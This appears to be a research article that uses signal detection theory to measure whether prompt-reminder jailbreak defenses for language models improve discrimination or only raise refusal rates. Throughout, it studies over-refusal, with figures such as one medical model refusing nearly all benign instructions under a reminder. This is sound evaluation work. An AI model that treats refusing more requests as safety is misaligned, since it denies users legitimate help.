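# Measuring the tradeoff between blocked attacks and wrongful refusals in language model defenses

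## Two ways a defense can raise the refusal rate

An inference-time defense is a safeguard that works while a language model is in use and leaves the model unchanged. Developers already train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get harmful answers anyway. Retraining a model takes time and money. Adding a paragraph to the prompt, or a filter between the user and the model, takes much less of both, and anyone who builds a product on somebody else's model can do it.

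Researchers mostly judge these defenses by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A defense can lower that rate in two ways: the model may tell harmful requests from benign ones better than before, or it may refuse more requests of every kind, turning away a nurse who asks about a lethal dose as well as a poisoner. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces the theory to work in the 1950s on signals in noisy communication channels. Psychologists then used it in experiments on hearing and sight, and others have since used it to study baggage screeners and medical tests.

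The ambiguity matters a good deal for prompt reminders, short texts that tell the model to be safe or responsible, because they could plausibly have either effect.

### The main families of defense

*GUARD-SLM* (2026) sorts inference-time defenses by whether they act before, during, or after the model writes its answer. Most of them can be grouped by mechanism into five families.

- Prompt reminders add a safety instruction around the user's request or to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.
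- Safe examples are sample exchanges, placed in the prompt, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.
- Request rewriting and analysis alter or inspect the user's message before the model answers it.
- Self-checking has the model review its own draft answer, sometimes with a second model's help, before the user sees it.
- External classifiers are separate models that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

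Reminders are old for this field, but researchers still use them as a baseline. *DoubtProbe* (2026) compares a new defense with nine earlier ones, including Self-Reminder from 2023, a method that puts refusals into the prompt as examples, and three versions of the classifier Llama Guard. Inference-time defenses like these are attractive for practical reasons. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes them as lightweight but warns that they may weaken when a harmful request unfolds over many steps.

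*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, also distinguishes detection (flagging a suspect request or answer) from mitigation (intervening to make it harmless). The difference matters for measurement because many detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the system blocks. A reminder has no such threshold, so its balance between blocked attacks and wrongful refusals depends on how the model responds to its wording.

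### Self-Reminder and its original result

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) borrows the idea of a self-reminder from psychology, where it means a cue that helps people keep to an intended behavior. The defense adds text before and after the user's request. The opening text begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and then asks for a responsible answer. The closing text repeats that first sentence after the word "Remember".

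They tested the reminder five times on each model, using 580 harmful requests that paired each of 58 jailbreak prompts with each of 10 malicious instructions. On the version of ChatGPT current in March 2023, attack success fell from 67.21% to 19.34%. It fell from 20.00% to 4.65% on GPT-4 and from 14.17% to 4.97% on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had not emphasized safety training, it fell only from 86.69% to 69.62%. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that a reminder can only draw on values that the model has already learned in training.

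The starting figure for ChatGPT is high partly because the team kept only jailbreak prompts that had worked on the undefended model more than 20% of the time. The models are also long out of date. A more recent test found a much smaller effect, though it tried the defense only on the least safe models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, then added Self-Reminder to the 17 that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of cases. The average violation rate among those 17 fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. They did not test whether the reminder would have done more for the safer models.

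Xie and colleagues checked for side effects by running ChatGPT with and without the reminder on twelve standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, translating from English to German and summarizing news. Most scores barely changed. The largest change was a drop in accuracy from 72.90% to 69.03% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the reminder seemed to push the model toward the noncommittal answer "neutral".

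These tasks are a poor measure of wrongful refusals, because nothing in a translation exercise looks dangerous and even an overcautious model is unlikely to refuse it. The requests most at risk of wrongful refusal are borderline benign ones, which are safe but resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. The 2023 experiments included no set of these requests. Xie and colleagues conceded that a handful of standard tasks could not show the defense's effect on every kind of user query.

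### Hits and false alarms

A request is either harmful or benign, and for now every response counts as either a refusal or compliance. This gives four possible outcomes, which have had standard names in signal detection theory for decades.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss (the attack succeeds) |
| Benign request | False alarm (over-refusal) | Correct rejection |

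"Correct rejection" is an awkward name here because it refers to a helpful answer. The model has rejected the idea that the request was harmful.

The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of benign requests that it refuses, which many papers call the over-refusal rate. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so these two rates determine all four cells. Attack success is roughly 1 minus H, as long as every response is either a refusal or a harmful answer. A paper that reports only attack success therefore leaves out the bottom row, which covers benign requests.

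Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain why one row is not enough. A change in the hit rate can come from a change in the ability to tell two things apart, a change in the tendency to say yes, or both. Neither subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate nor calculating the percentage of correct answers reliably separates these causes. In one of their examples, studies of juries found that the judge's instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. A prompt reminder is also an instruction about how careful to be, but language models are not juries, so the analogy only suggests what to look for.

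### Discrimination and the refusal threshold

The theory starts by assuming that the model's processing of each request produces a single number, the strength of the evidence that the request is harmful. Benign requests mostly produce low numbers and harmful ones high numbers, but both vary. A plot of how often each number occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, with benign requests on the left and harmful ones on the right. Because the curves overlap, a harmless question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might score higher than a politely worded request for help with fraud.

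The model refuses everything to the right of a vertical cut somewhere along the axis. H is the part of the harmful curve to the right of the cut, and FA is the part of the benign curve to the right of it. Moving the cut left raises both, and moving it right lowers both. To raise H and lower FA at once, a defense has to make the curves overlap less.

Two quantities describe this picture. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The refusal threshold, c, is the position of the cut relative to the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from the two refusal rates:

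d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. It has no finite value at 0% or 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate.

A d′ of 0 means that the model refuses harmful and benign requests equally often. When c is 0, the threshold is midway between the two curves, and the model misses harmful requests as often as it wrongly refuses benign ones. The model refuses more readily as c falls, leaning toward complying when c is positive and toward refusing when it is negative. Psychologists call a low threshold "liberal" because it produces more yes answers. Here yes means refusal, so a liberal model is one most people would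 call cautious. The formulas fully separate d′ and c only if both curves are normal and equally wide.

For a model with d′ = 1.5 and c = 1.2, rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c = −0.45 and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c = −1.95, so the model refuses about 33% of harmful requests and about 3% of benign ones. If a defense moves c to 0 and leaves d′ unchanged, H rises to about 77% and FA to about 23%. Attack success falls from 67% to 23%, but the model is no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, and it now refuses about 227 of every 1,000 benign requests instead of 26.

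Other defenses could have reached the same 77%:

| | d′ | c | H | FA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.5 | 1.2 | 33% | 3% | 67% |
| Threshold shift only | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Better discrimination, same c | 3.9 | 1.2 | 77% | under 0.1% | 23% |
| Better discrimination, same FA | 2.7 | 0.6 | 77% | 3% | 23% |

The last column alone does not distinguish the three defenses, although one wrongly refuses almost no innocent users and another refuses nearly a quarter of them. In the bottom row, discrimination has clearly improved and the defense refuses no additional benign requests, yet c has fallen by half. This happens because the peak of the harmful curve has moved farther from the benign one, which also moves the midpoint between them. A lower c therefore does not prove that a defense has only shifted the threshold, and d′ is needed as well to tell.

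The z scale also changes how the 2023 results compare. If H is 1 minus attack success, the reminder raised z(H) by about 1.31 on ChatGPT and 0.84 on GPT-4, but by only 0.58 on Llama-2 and 0.60 on Vicuna. These numbers are rough because each is computed from an average over ten instructions as if it were a single rate. Vicuna had no safety training but still moved about as far as the well-trained Llama-2. This weakens the argument that a reminder works only if the model has trained values. Much of the apparent difference between the two models comes from their different starting attack success rates.

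### What three common test sets can supply

HarmBench, XSTest and OR-Bench turn up again and again in this literature, and they do not measure the same things.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviors: 200 standard requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. Researchers run attacks on these and count how many succeed. Because the set has no harmless requests, it can be used to measure H under attack but not FA.

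For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. These questions share vocabulary with dangerous ones; one asks how to kill weeds in a garden. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible. XSTest can therefore be used to measure both rates, but its H is for questions with no attack attached, and the paper cautions that the unsafe questions are not a full test of safety.

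*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into about 80,000 harmless ones that still look suspicious. A panel of three other models voted out any that remained harmful. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts, so it too can be used to measure both FA and an H without attacks. Many studies use only its hard subset, about 1,000 safe prompts that several leading models had refused. FA on that subset will be far higher than the rate ordinary users would see.

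Computing d′ requires both rates, so a study that uses HarmBench has to take its benign requests from another source. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), for example, combines it with XSTest. The resulting d′ measures how well a model separates those specific harmful and benign requests. Replacing the benign requests with easier ones would raise d′ without any change in the model.

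### Two hypotheses about reminders

Gupta and Tanwisuth set out the two rival explanations for a model that refuses more harmful requests under a new system prompt.

One possibility, the threshold hypothesis, is that the reminder leaves the evidence unchanged but the model refuses on less of it. In the picture, the two curves stay in place and the cut moves left. If this is right, d′ should stay about the same, c should fall, and H and FA should both rise. The new wrongful refusals should be mainly of borderline benign requests, because those lie closest to the cut. Harmless translation exercises should be unaffected, which matches the results of the 2023 side-effect tests.

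The discrimination hypothesis is also supported by a reasonable argument. Xie and colleagues suggested that many jailbreaks work by steering ChatGPT into a "mode" where its safety training no longer governs the answer, and that a reminder at the outermost level of the prompt makes this harder. If so, the reminder would restore evidence of harm that the jailbreak had hidden. Disguised harmful requests would move to the right, while benign ones, which were never disguised, would stay where they were. This predicts a higher d′, with H rising and FA flat or falling. It makes no firm prediction about c, which would fall if FA stayed flat and could hold steady if FA dropped.

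A reminder might do some of both, and it might also make discrimination worse. Nakao and Takemoto measured refusals of benign instructions as well as violations. They found no significant change in over-refusal across the 17 models, but the rate rose from 7.0% to 96.3% in one small medical model, medgemma-4b-it. With the reminder in place, every model had a violation rate of at least 71.9%. Taken at face value, these results mean that medgemma-4b-it refused nearly every benign instruction while still carrying out most of the harmful ones. A change in threshold alone cannot produce that pattern. Either discrimination collapsed, or the judge's separate scales for harmful and benign instructions are not comparable.

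For ChatGPT in 2023, the fall in attack success from 67.21% to 19.34% is equally compatible with both hypotheses, but they imply very different rates of wrongful refusal. Suppose the undefended model refused 1% of some set of borderline benign requests. If the whole gain of 1.31 in z(H) came from a threshold shift, z(FA) rose by the same amount, and the reminder raised wrongful refusals on that set to between 15% and 16%. From a starting point of 5%, they would have risen to about 37%. If the whole gain came from discrimination, d′ rose by 1.31, FA stayed the same, and the reminder caused no additional wrongful refusals on that set.

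## What two refusal rates can and cannot show

Measuring H and FA with and without a defense is sometimes enough to show, without any theory, whether the defense only shifted the threshold. A threshold shift moves H and FA in the same direction, so a defense that raises H while FA stays flat or falls must have changed something else, provided that the difference is too large to be sampling noise.

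Any defense should also do better than refusing requests at random, which blocks more attacks too. Suppose a model refuses 33% of harmful requests (H) and 3% of benign ones (FA). Adding a filter that refuses a random fifth of the requests the model would have answered raises H to 46% and FA to 22%. A defense with the same FA and an H below 46% is therefore worse than random refusal.

The hard cases are defenses that raise both rates and clear this floor. Judging them requires the undefended model's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the set of all pairs of H and FA that the model could reach as its threshold moved. The defense only shifted the threshold if the defended model's pair lies on that curve, but it improved discrimination if the pair lies above it. The undefended model's two refusal rates give only one point on the curve, so we have to assume the rest.

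### Equal and unequal spread

Mickes, Flowe and Wixted point out in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* that many ROC curves pass through any one point. They call d′ computed from a single pair of rates a theoretical stand-in for an unmeasured curve. The formula for d′ selects the curve z(H) = d′ + z(FA), which is a straight line with a slope of 1 when plotted on z scales. This is the right curve if the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and benign requests.

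If both distributions are normal but one is wider, the plot is still a straight line with a different slope:

z(H) = a + s·z(FA)

Here the slope s is the spread of the benign curve divided by the spread of the harmful one. A slope below 1 means that harmful requests vary more than benign ones in how harmful they look. That would not be surprising in a test set that mixes blunt harmful requests with disguised ones.

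Suppose a model's true curve is z(H) = 2 + 0.7·z(FA), and a reminder only lowers the model's threshold, raising FA from 2% to 20%.

| | FA | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 2% | 71% | 2.62 | 0.75 |
| With the reminder | 20% | 92% | 2.25 | −0.28 |

The ROC curve is the same in both rows, but d′ drops by 0.36. A researcher who trusted the equal-spread formula would wrongly conclude that the reminder had made the model worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones. A shift in threshold alone changes d′ by (s − 1) times the change in z(FA). When the slope s is above 1, a reminder that only makes the model refuse more appears to improve discrimination.

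An unchanged d′ is not conclusive either. If a defense moves a model from an FA of 2% and an H of 71% to an FA of 20% and an H of 96%, d′ stays the same under the equal-spread assumption, and the researcher would report a pure threshold shift. But if the true slope is 0.7, a threshold shift would raise H only to 92% at that FA, so the defense blocked more attacks than a shift alone could.

There is a corrected index, d_a, which allows for unequal spread:

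d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

It equals 2.32 in both rows of the example, as it should. But calculating it requires the slope s, which can't be estimated from a single pair of rates. Estimating s takes several pairs from the same system at different thresholds. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* describes a possible workaround, which is to pool the single pairs of many observers and estimate one shared spread for all of them. For language models, this would mean assuming that different models have the same slope.

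### Slopes measured in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured such slopes for factual questions, not refusals. The study asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 8,000 trivia and search-engine questions. The models were Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, and an instruction-tuned Mistral model. Each model answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the next word is chosen. The evidence variable, used to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Treating each level of this score as a possible threshold gave a whole ROC curve for every condition.

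The paper reports a slope below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84, with the instruction-tuned models at the lower end. The usual slope in human recognition memory is about 0.80. If slopes for refusals fell in the same range as the paper's, a pure threshold shift that took FA from 2% to 20% would lower d′ by between 0.2 and 0.6. Results about trivia can't establish that they do, but they make equal spread a poor default assumption. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives a similar warning about human detection tasks, where trials with a target often vary more than trials without one.

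Cacioli also found that raising the temperature changed more than the threshold. It was expected to move only the threshold, because it flattens the model's word probabilities without changing the computation that produced them. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, c moved as expected, but the area under the ROC curve also grew by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, since the base model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answer the model writes as well as how confident it looks, so the set of correct and incorrect answers being sorted had changed. Refusal experiments avoid this problem because a request is harmful or benign before the model responds, but the result is still a reason to test whether a supposed threshold control also changes discrimination.

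A small exploratory test in the same study is closer to a prompt reminder. A system prompt that asked for caution made the two instruction-tuned models decline 8% to 11% of the questions. The prompt changed c by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, and Cacioli suspects that it disrupted the models' processing. The d_a values need some care because the paper's printed formula multiplies z(H) by s, which is correct only if s is the inverse of the ratio the paper defines.

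The study's own measures also conflict. At a temperature of 1.0 on the trivia questions, Mistral has a higher d_a than the instruction-tuned Llama (1.97 against 1.39) but a smaller area under the curve (0.71 against 0.77). Cacioli calls Mistral the better discriminator because of its d_a, but warns that this value is unstable and probably too high. Llama is better by area under the curve, which does not require assuming normal curves.

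### Which indices a threshold shift can improve

That area, called the AUC, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a perfect one. Two simpler indices are common in machine learning. Youden's J is H − FA. Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − FA, which equals (1 + J)/2, so it always ranks defenses in the same order as J. The comparison also includes the ratio H/FA because of its history in eyewitness research.

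The first three rows below show the earlier example model, with equal spread and d′ = 1.5, at three thresholds. The last row shows the earlier defense that improved discrimination at the same FA.

| | H | FA | J | Balanced accuracy | H/FA | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1.2 | 32.6% | 2.6% | 0.30 | 65% | 13 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| c = 0 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 0.55 | 77% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
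| c = −1.2 | 97.4% | 67.4% | 0.30 | 65% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Better discrimination, c = 0.6 | 77.3% | 2.6% | 0.75 | 87% | 30 | 2.7 | 0.97 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.2 to 0 nearly doubles J and adds twelve points to balanced accuracy without improving discrimination. Lowering it further erases both gains. J rises as the threshold falls only while harmful requests are denser than benign ones at the threshold. This is usually the case for an undefended model under attack, since it answers many of the attacks and refuses few benign requests. Almost anything that makes the model more reluctant to answer will therefore raise J. If a paper reports a better balance between safety and helpfulness on this basis, the defense may only have shifted the threshold.

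Ordinary accuracy has the same weakness. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B separated its future refusals from its future answers better than GPT-5.2 did (d′ of 3.29 against 2.40). Yet its predictions were right less often (80.0% against 88.9%), because it predicted refusal far too readily (c = −0.86).

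The AUC is the safest of these indices when it is computed from real scores. Computing it from a single pair of rates reintroduces the assumptions. With equal spread, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, so it gives no information beyond d′. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, describe the only alternative that avoids a model of the curve, which is to join the point to the two corners of the plot with straight lines and measure the area underneath. They warn that this area will probably be too low, because real ROC curves bend outward. The area equals (1 + H − FA)/2, so an "AUC" calculated from yes-or-no labels is balanced accuracy, and a threshold shift can raise it.

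### Rates of 0% and 100%

Good models often refuse none of the benign requests in a test, so calculating d′ requires the log-linear correction, the small adjustment to the counts that was described earlier. In a hearing-aid trial, *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, the correction changed 24 detections out of 24 to 24.5 out of 25, or 98%. Gupta and Tanwisuth apply the same correction to refusals.

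When a refusal rate is 0% or 100%, the corrected d′ depends on the size of the test. With no refusals in 100 benign requests, the corrected FA is about 0.5% and z(FA) is −2.58. With none in 1,000, the corrected FA is about 0.05% and z(FA) is −3.29. The model refused no benign requests in either test, but its d′ is 0.7 higher in the longer one. Similarly, a perfect score gives a d′ of 5.7 on 200 harmful and 250 benign requests, but only 3.7 on 14 of each. Comparisons of d′ between defenses with near-perfect scores are therefore unreliable when the test sets differ in size.

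The correction adds no information about the true rate, either. If a model wrongly refuses a share p of benign requests, the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so seeing none in 100 is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 3%. For a model with an H of 77%, a true FA of 3% implies a d′ of 2.6, and a true FA of 0.1% implies 3.8. Even if a defense increased the true FA tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a test of 100 requests would still show no refusals more than a third of the time. Borderline requests reduce this problem by raising FA far enough above zero that a change in it can be detected.

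### How precise d′ is

Even away from the floor, H and FA are estimates from a limited number of requests. For N_h harmful and N_b benign requests, the standard error of d′ is approximately

SE(d′) = √{ H(1 − H)/[N_h·φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA)/[N_b·φ(z(FA))²] }

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. That height shrinks toward the tails, so the same sampling error in a rate becomes a larger error in z when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. These are the results for 200 harmful and 250 benign requests, which is the size of XSTest:

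| H | FA | d′ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 2% | 3.7 | 0.24 |
| 98% | 1% | 4.4 | 0.31 |

The standard error of d′ is typically 0.2 to 0.3 for a model that handles most of the set correctly. A comparison with and without a defense has two such errors. If each is 0.24 and they are treated as independent, d′ has to change by almost 0.7 to be significant at the conventional 95% level. Running both conditions on the same requests helps, because a request that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other. Resampling the requests while keeping each one's two outcomes together takes this correlation into account.

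The standard error is much larger in small tests. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open models 850 requests each, but cost limited them to samples of 28 to 30 for the three frontier models. If a model receives 14 harmful and 14 benign requests, and refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the benign ones, the standard error is about 0.65. The formula also treats every request as independent. The harmful requests in the Self-Reminder study reused the same jailbreak prompts and instructions in different pairings, so they provided less information than the same number of unrelated requests would have.

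The standard error of c is exactly half that of d′, because c is half of a sum of the same two z values. A study can therefore detect a threshold shift half as large as the smallest change in d′ it can detect. If reminders produce a significant change in c but not in d′, the test may have missed a modest gain in discrimination, so the result supports the threshold hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. A confidence interval for the change in d′ shows how large a gain is still consistent with the data.

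### A value for a model and a test set

Gondil's study of self-prediction illustrates how much d′ can vary with the test items. GPT-5.2's d′ was 2.40 overall, 1.78 on requests that it almost always answered, and only 0.51 on requests that it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Across the four models, d′ dropped by 40% to 75% at the boundary between answering and refusing. Some of this drop follows from how Gondil sorted the requests, since behavior that varies between attempts is bound to be hard to predict.

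The mix of items can also distort a comparison between conditions. For example, harmful requests might score on average 1.5 standard deviations above borderline benign ones and 3.5 above ordinary benign ones, with equal spread in each group. At a threshold where the model refuses 77% of harmful requests, it refuses 23% of the borderline set and 0.3% of the ordinary set. Pooling the two benign sets in equal numbers gives an FA of 11.5% and a d′ of 1.95. If the threshold is then lowered until H is 93%, the pooled FA rises to 26% and d′ rises to 2.14. Discrimination appears to have improved, although only the threshold has changed. This happens because pooling easy and hard requests makes the benign distribution wide and lopsided, which has much the same effect as a slope above 1. Separate false-alarm rates would have given a d′ of 1.5 for the borderline set and 3.5 for the ordinary set at both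 thresholds.

### The dispute over police lineups

Eyewitness researchers had a similar argument about police lineups. In a traditional lineup, the witness sees all the faces at once. In 1985 the psychologists Lindsay and Wells proposed showing them one at a time. In their experiment, as Wixted and Mickes recount, the sequential method cut identifications of an innocent suspect from 42% to 17%, while identifications of a guilty suspect fell only from 57% to 50%. Later experiments often found the same pattern, and researchers summarized it with the ratio H/FA, which they called the diagnosticity ratio. By 2013, 30% of American law enforcement agencies had adopted sequential lineups, either in place of traditional ones or as an option.

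In the table of indices above, H/FA goes from 1.4 to 13 as one observer's threshold rises, even though the observer's discrimination stays constant. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, describe the ratio as mixing up accuracy with willingness to choose. If seeing faces one at a time only makes witnesses more reluctant to pick anybody, the ratio goes up and the method looks more accurate. Ebbesen and Flowe raised this possibility in 2002. Ten years later Palmer and Brewer, in *Sequential Lineup Presentation Promotes Less-Biased Criterion Setting but Does Not Improve Discriminability*, reanalyzed 22 experiments with a signal detection model built for lineups and reached the conclusion in their title. In the same year Wixted and Mickes, in *The Field of Eyewitness Memory Should Abandon Probative Value*, urged the field to measure whole ROC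 curves instead of using such ratios.

Replacing the ratio with d′ would not have settled the dispute. Mickes and colleagues quote average rates from a 2011 review: 52% and 28% for simultaneous lineups, and 44% and 15% for sequential ones. The basic formula gives a d′ of 0.63 for the simultaneous method and 0.89 for the sequential method, which still favors the sequential method. But that formula describes a yes-or-no decision about one item, and a lineup offers a choice among several faces. Mickes and colleagues showed that ROC curves drawn through the two points could make the sequential method better, equal or worse. They then collected confidence ratings to trace the actual curves, and found that the simultaneous method appeared to discriminate better.

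A witness at a police lineup can pick the suspect, pick one of the other faces, or pick nobody. *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, a 2015 reply, argues that ROC analysis forces these three outcomes into two. The same objection applies to language models, which can ask a clarifying question or give partial help instead of refusing or complying. Wixted and Mickes answered in 2018 that the debate had mixed up two questions. Police want the procedure that sorts suspects best in practice, and the area under the measured curve is the right guide to that. A theory of memory concerns the hidden signals behind a witness's choice, which can only be estimated with a model of the task. The measured area and the model's estimate can rank procedures differently.

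In *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020) addressed the question about memory by refitting the 22 experiments. Discrimination was almost equal, at 0.91 for simultaneous lineups and 0.99 for sequential ones, but the threshold was clearly higher for sequential lineups. The team had to assume equal spread because those experiments had recorded only yes-or-no decisions. They therefore ran a new experiment with confidence ratings and 589 participants, and again found a shift in willingness to choose but no significant difference in discrimination.

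More recent evidence tends to favor the older method, simultaneous lineups. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, analyzed an experiment with 6,230 participants and found a d′ of 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. Witnesses in this experiment saw every face even after choosing one, and false-alarm rates were nearly the same for both methods, so the shift toward caution had also disappeared. It may still be an open question whether sequential lineups do any harm, but later research has not supported the claim that they improve accuracy, and official advice has changed accordingly. The International Association of Chiefs of Police dropped its preference for sequential lineups in 2016, and a Justice Department memo in January 2017 allowed either method.

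### The minimum a study has to report

Wixted and Mickes's 2018 paper has an example that applies directly to defenses. Procedure A has an H of 80% and an FA of 5%, while procedure B has 60% and 2%. Suppose that instructing witnesses to be cautious lowers A to 65% and 2%. A then has a higher H than B at the same FA, so there is no reason to switch to B. The equivalent test for a prompt reminder is to compare it with a plain instruction to refuse more often, worded so that both produce the same FA. If the reminder blocks no more attacks than the plain instruction, its safety wording does not improve discrimination over that instruction.

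Few studies include such a control. To separate the two hypotheses at all, a study needs to report at least the following:

- The number of refusals and the number of requests, for harmful and benign requests separately, with and without the defense, on the same model and the same items. Percentages alone hide the sample size, and with it the effect of any correction.
- A benign set that includes enough borderline requests to lift FA off the floor, with its rate kept separate from that of ordinary requests.
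- The rule for counting responses that are neither refusals nor full answers, since a different rule can change both rates.
- Confidence intervals for the changes in d′ and c, calculated in a way that respects the pairing of items.
- If both rates moved in the same direction, either a second operating point for each condition or a check that the conclusion holds for slopes other than 1, for instance from 0.5 to 1.5. Defenses that produce a score can supply the whole curve.

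## Published benchmark tables, recomputed

Several studies have measured how often language models refuse harmful and benign requests, with and without a safety instruction in the prompt. The studies report neither d′ nor c, so all values of both below, and their standard errors, are new calculations from the rates in the published tables.

The largest of these tables comes from *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven defenses on six small open models. The team used XSTest's safe and unsafe questions without any attack attached. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the team checked 200 of the labels by hand.

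For example, Llama-3.1-8B without a defense accepted 7.5% of the unsafe questions, so H is 92.5% and z(H) is 1.44. It fully refused 4.8% of the safe questions, so FA is 4.8% and z(FA) is −1.66. This gives d′ = 1.44 + 1.66 = 3.10 and c = −½(1.44 − 1.66) = 0.11. With Self-Reminder, H rose to 97.0% and FA to 11.7%, so d′ = 1.88 + 1.19 = 3.07 and c = −½(1.88 − 1.19) = −0.35. Self-Reminder barely changed discrimination but lowered the refusal threshold by almost half a standard deviation.

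### Self-Reminder on five models

The table below shows the same calculation for every model with Self-Reminder results. Gemma-2-9B is absent because it does not accept a system prompt. Each ± is one standard error, calculated as if the two conditions were independent. Both conditions use the same questions, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

| Model | H | FA | d′ | c | Change in d′ |
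|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% → 97.0% | 4.8% → 11.7% | 3.10 → 3.07 | 0.11 → −0.35 | −0.03 ± 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.9% → 79.0% | 6.8% → 9.6% | 2.40 → 2.11 | 0.29 → 0.25 | −0.29 ± 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 72.0% → 72.2% | 0.4% → 0.8% | 3.23 → 3.00 | 1.03 → 0.91 | −0.24 ± 0.44 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.5% → 66.5% | 0.8% → 3.2% | 2.89 → 2.28 | 0.96 → 0.71 | −0.61 ± 0.33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.0% → 81.5% | 8.0% → 2.4% | 2.44 → 2.87 | 0.18 → 0.54 | +0.43 ± 0.26 |

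Llama is the only one of the five that fits the threshold hypothesis. This result holds reasonably well even if the two distributions have unequal spread. With a slope of 0.7, a pure shift to the same FA would have produced an H of 96.2%, which is within two questions out of 200 of the observed 97.0%.

The reminder made Qwen more lenient instead, and Qwen lost fewer correct refusals than it would have under a threshold shift. On DeepSeek and Phi, H fell while FA rose, which no threshold shift can produce, whatever the slope. But the counts are small. Phi refused four fewer unsafe questions and six more safe ones. On Mistral, most of the apparent loss comes from a single extra refusal, two out of 250 instead of one.

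No change in d′ is as large as twice its standard error. The change in c is more than twice its standard error for two models, Llama (−0.46 ± 0.14) and Qwen (+0.36 ± 0.13), and the two changes have opposite signs. So the same reminder made one model stricter and the other laxer. Three of the five models accepted more unsafe questions with the reminder than without it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary user queries from the Open Assistant collection. Self-Reminder changed the full refusal rate on these by no more than 1.6 points on any model. On Llama, the rate rose from 1.6% to 2.8%, compared with a seven-point rise on XSTest. A study using only ordinary queries would have found that the reminder caused almost no increase in wrongful refusals.

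### Faults in the table

The text accompanying the table swaps XSTest's sample sizes, giving 250 unsafe and 200 safe questions instead of 200 unsafe and 250 safe. The published percentages seem to be based on the correct counts, since most of the unsafe rates are multiples of 0.5% (1/200) and most of the safe rates are multiples of 0.4% (1/250). The standard errors above use the correct counts. By the same reasoning, the Open Assistant rates look like fractions of about 254 queries, not the stated 1,000.

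XSTest refusal rates are missing for seven of the 66 combinations of model and defense, including Self-Reminder on Gemma. This leaves 59 usable pairs.

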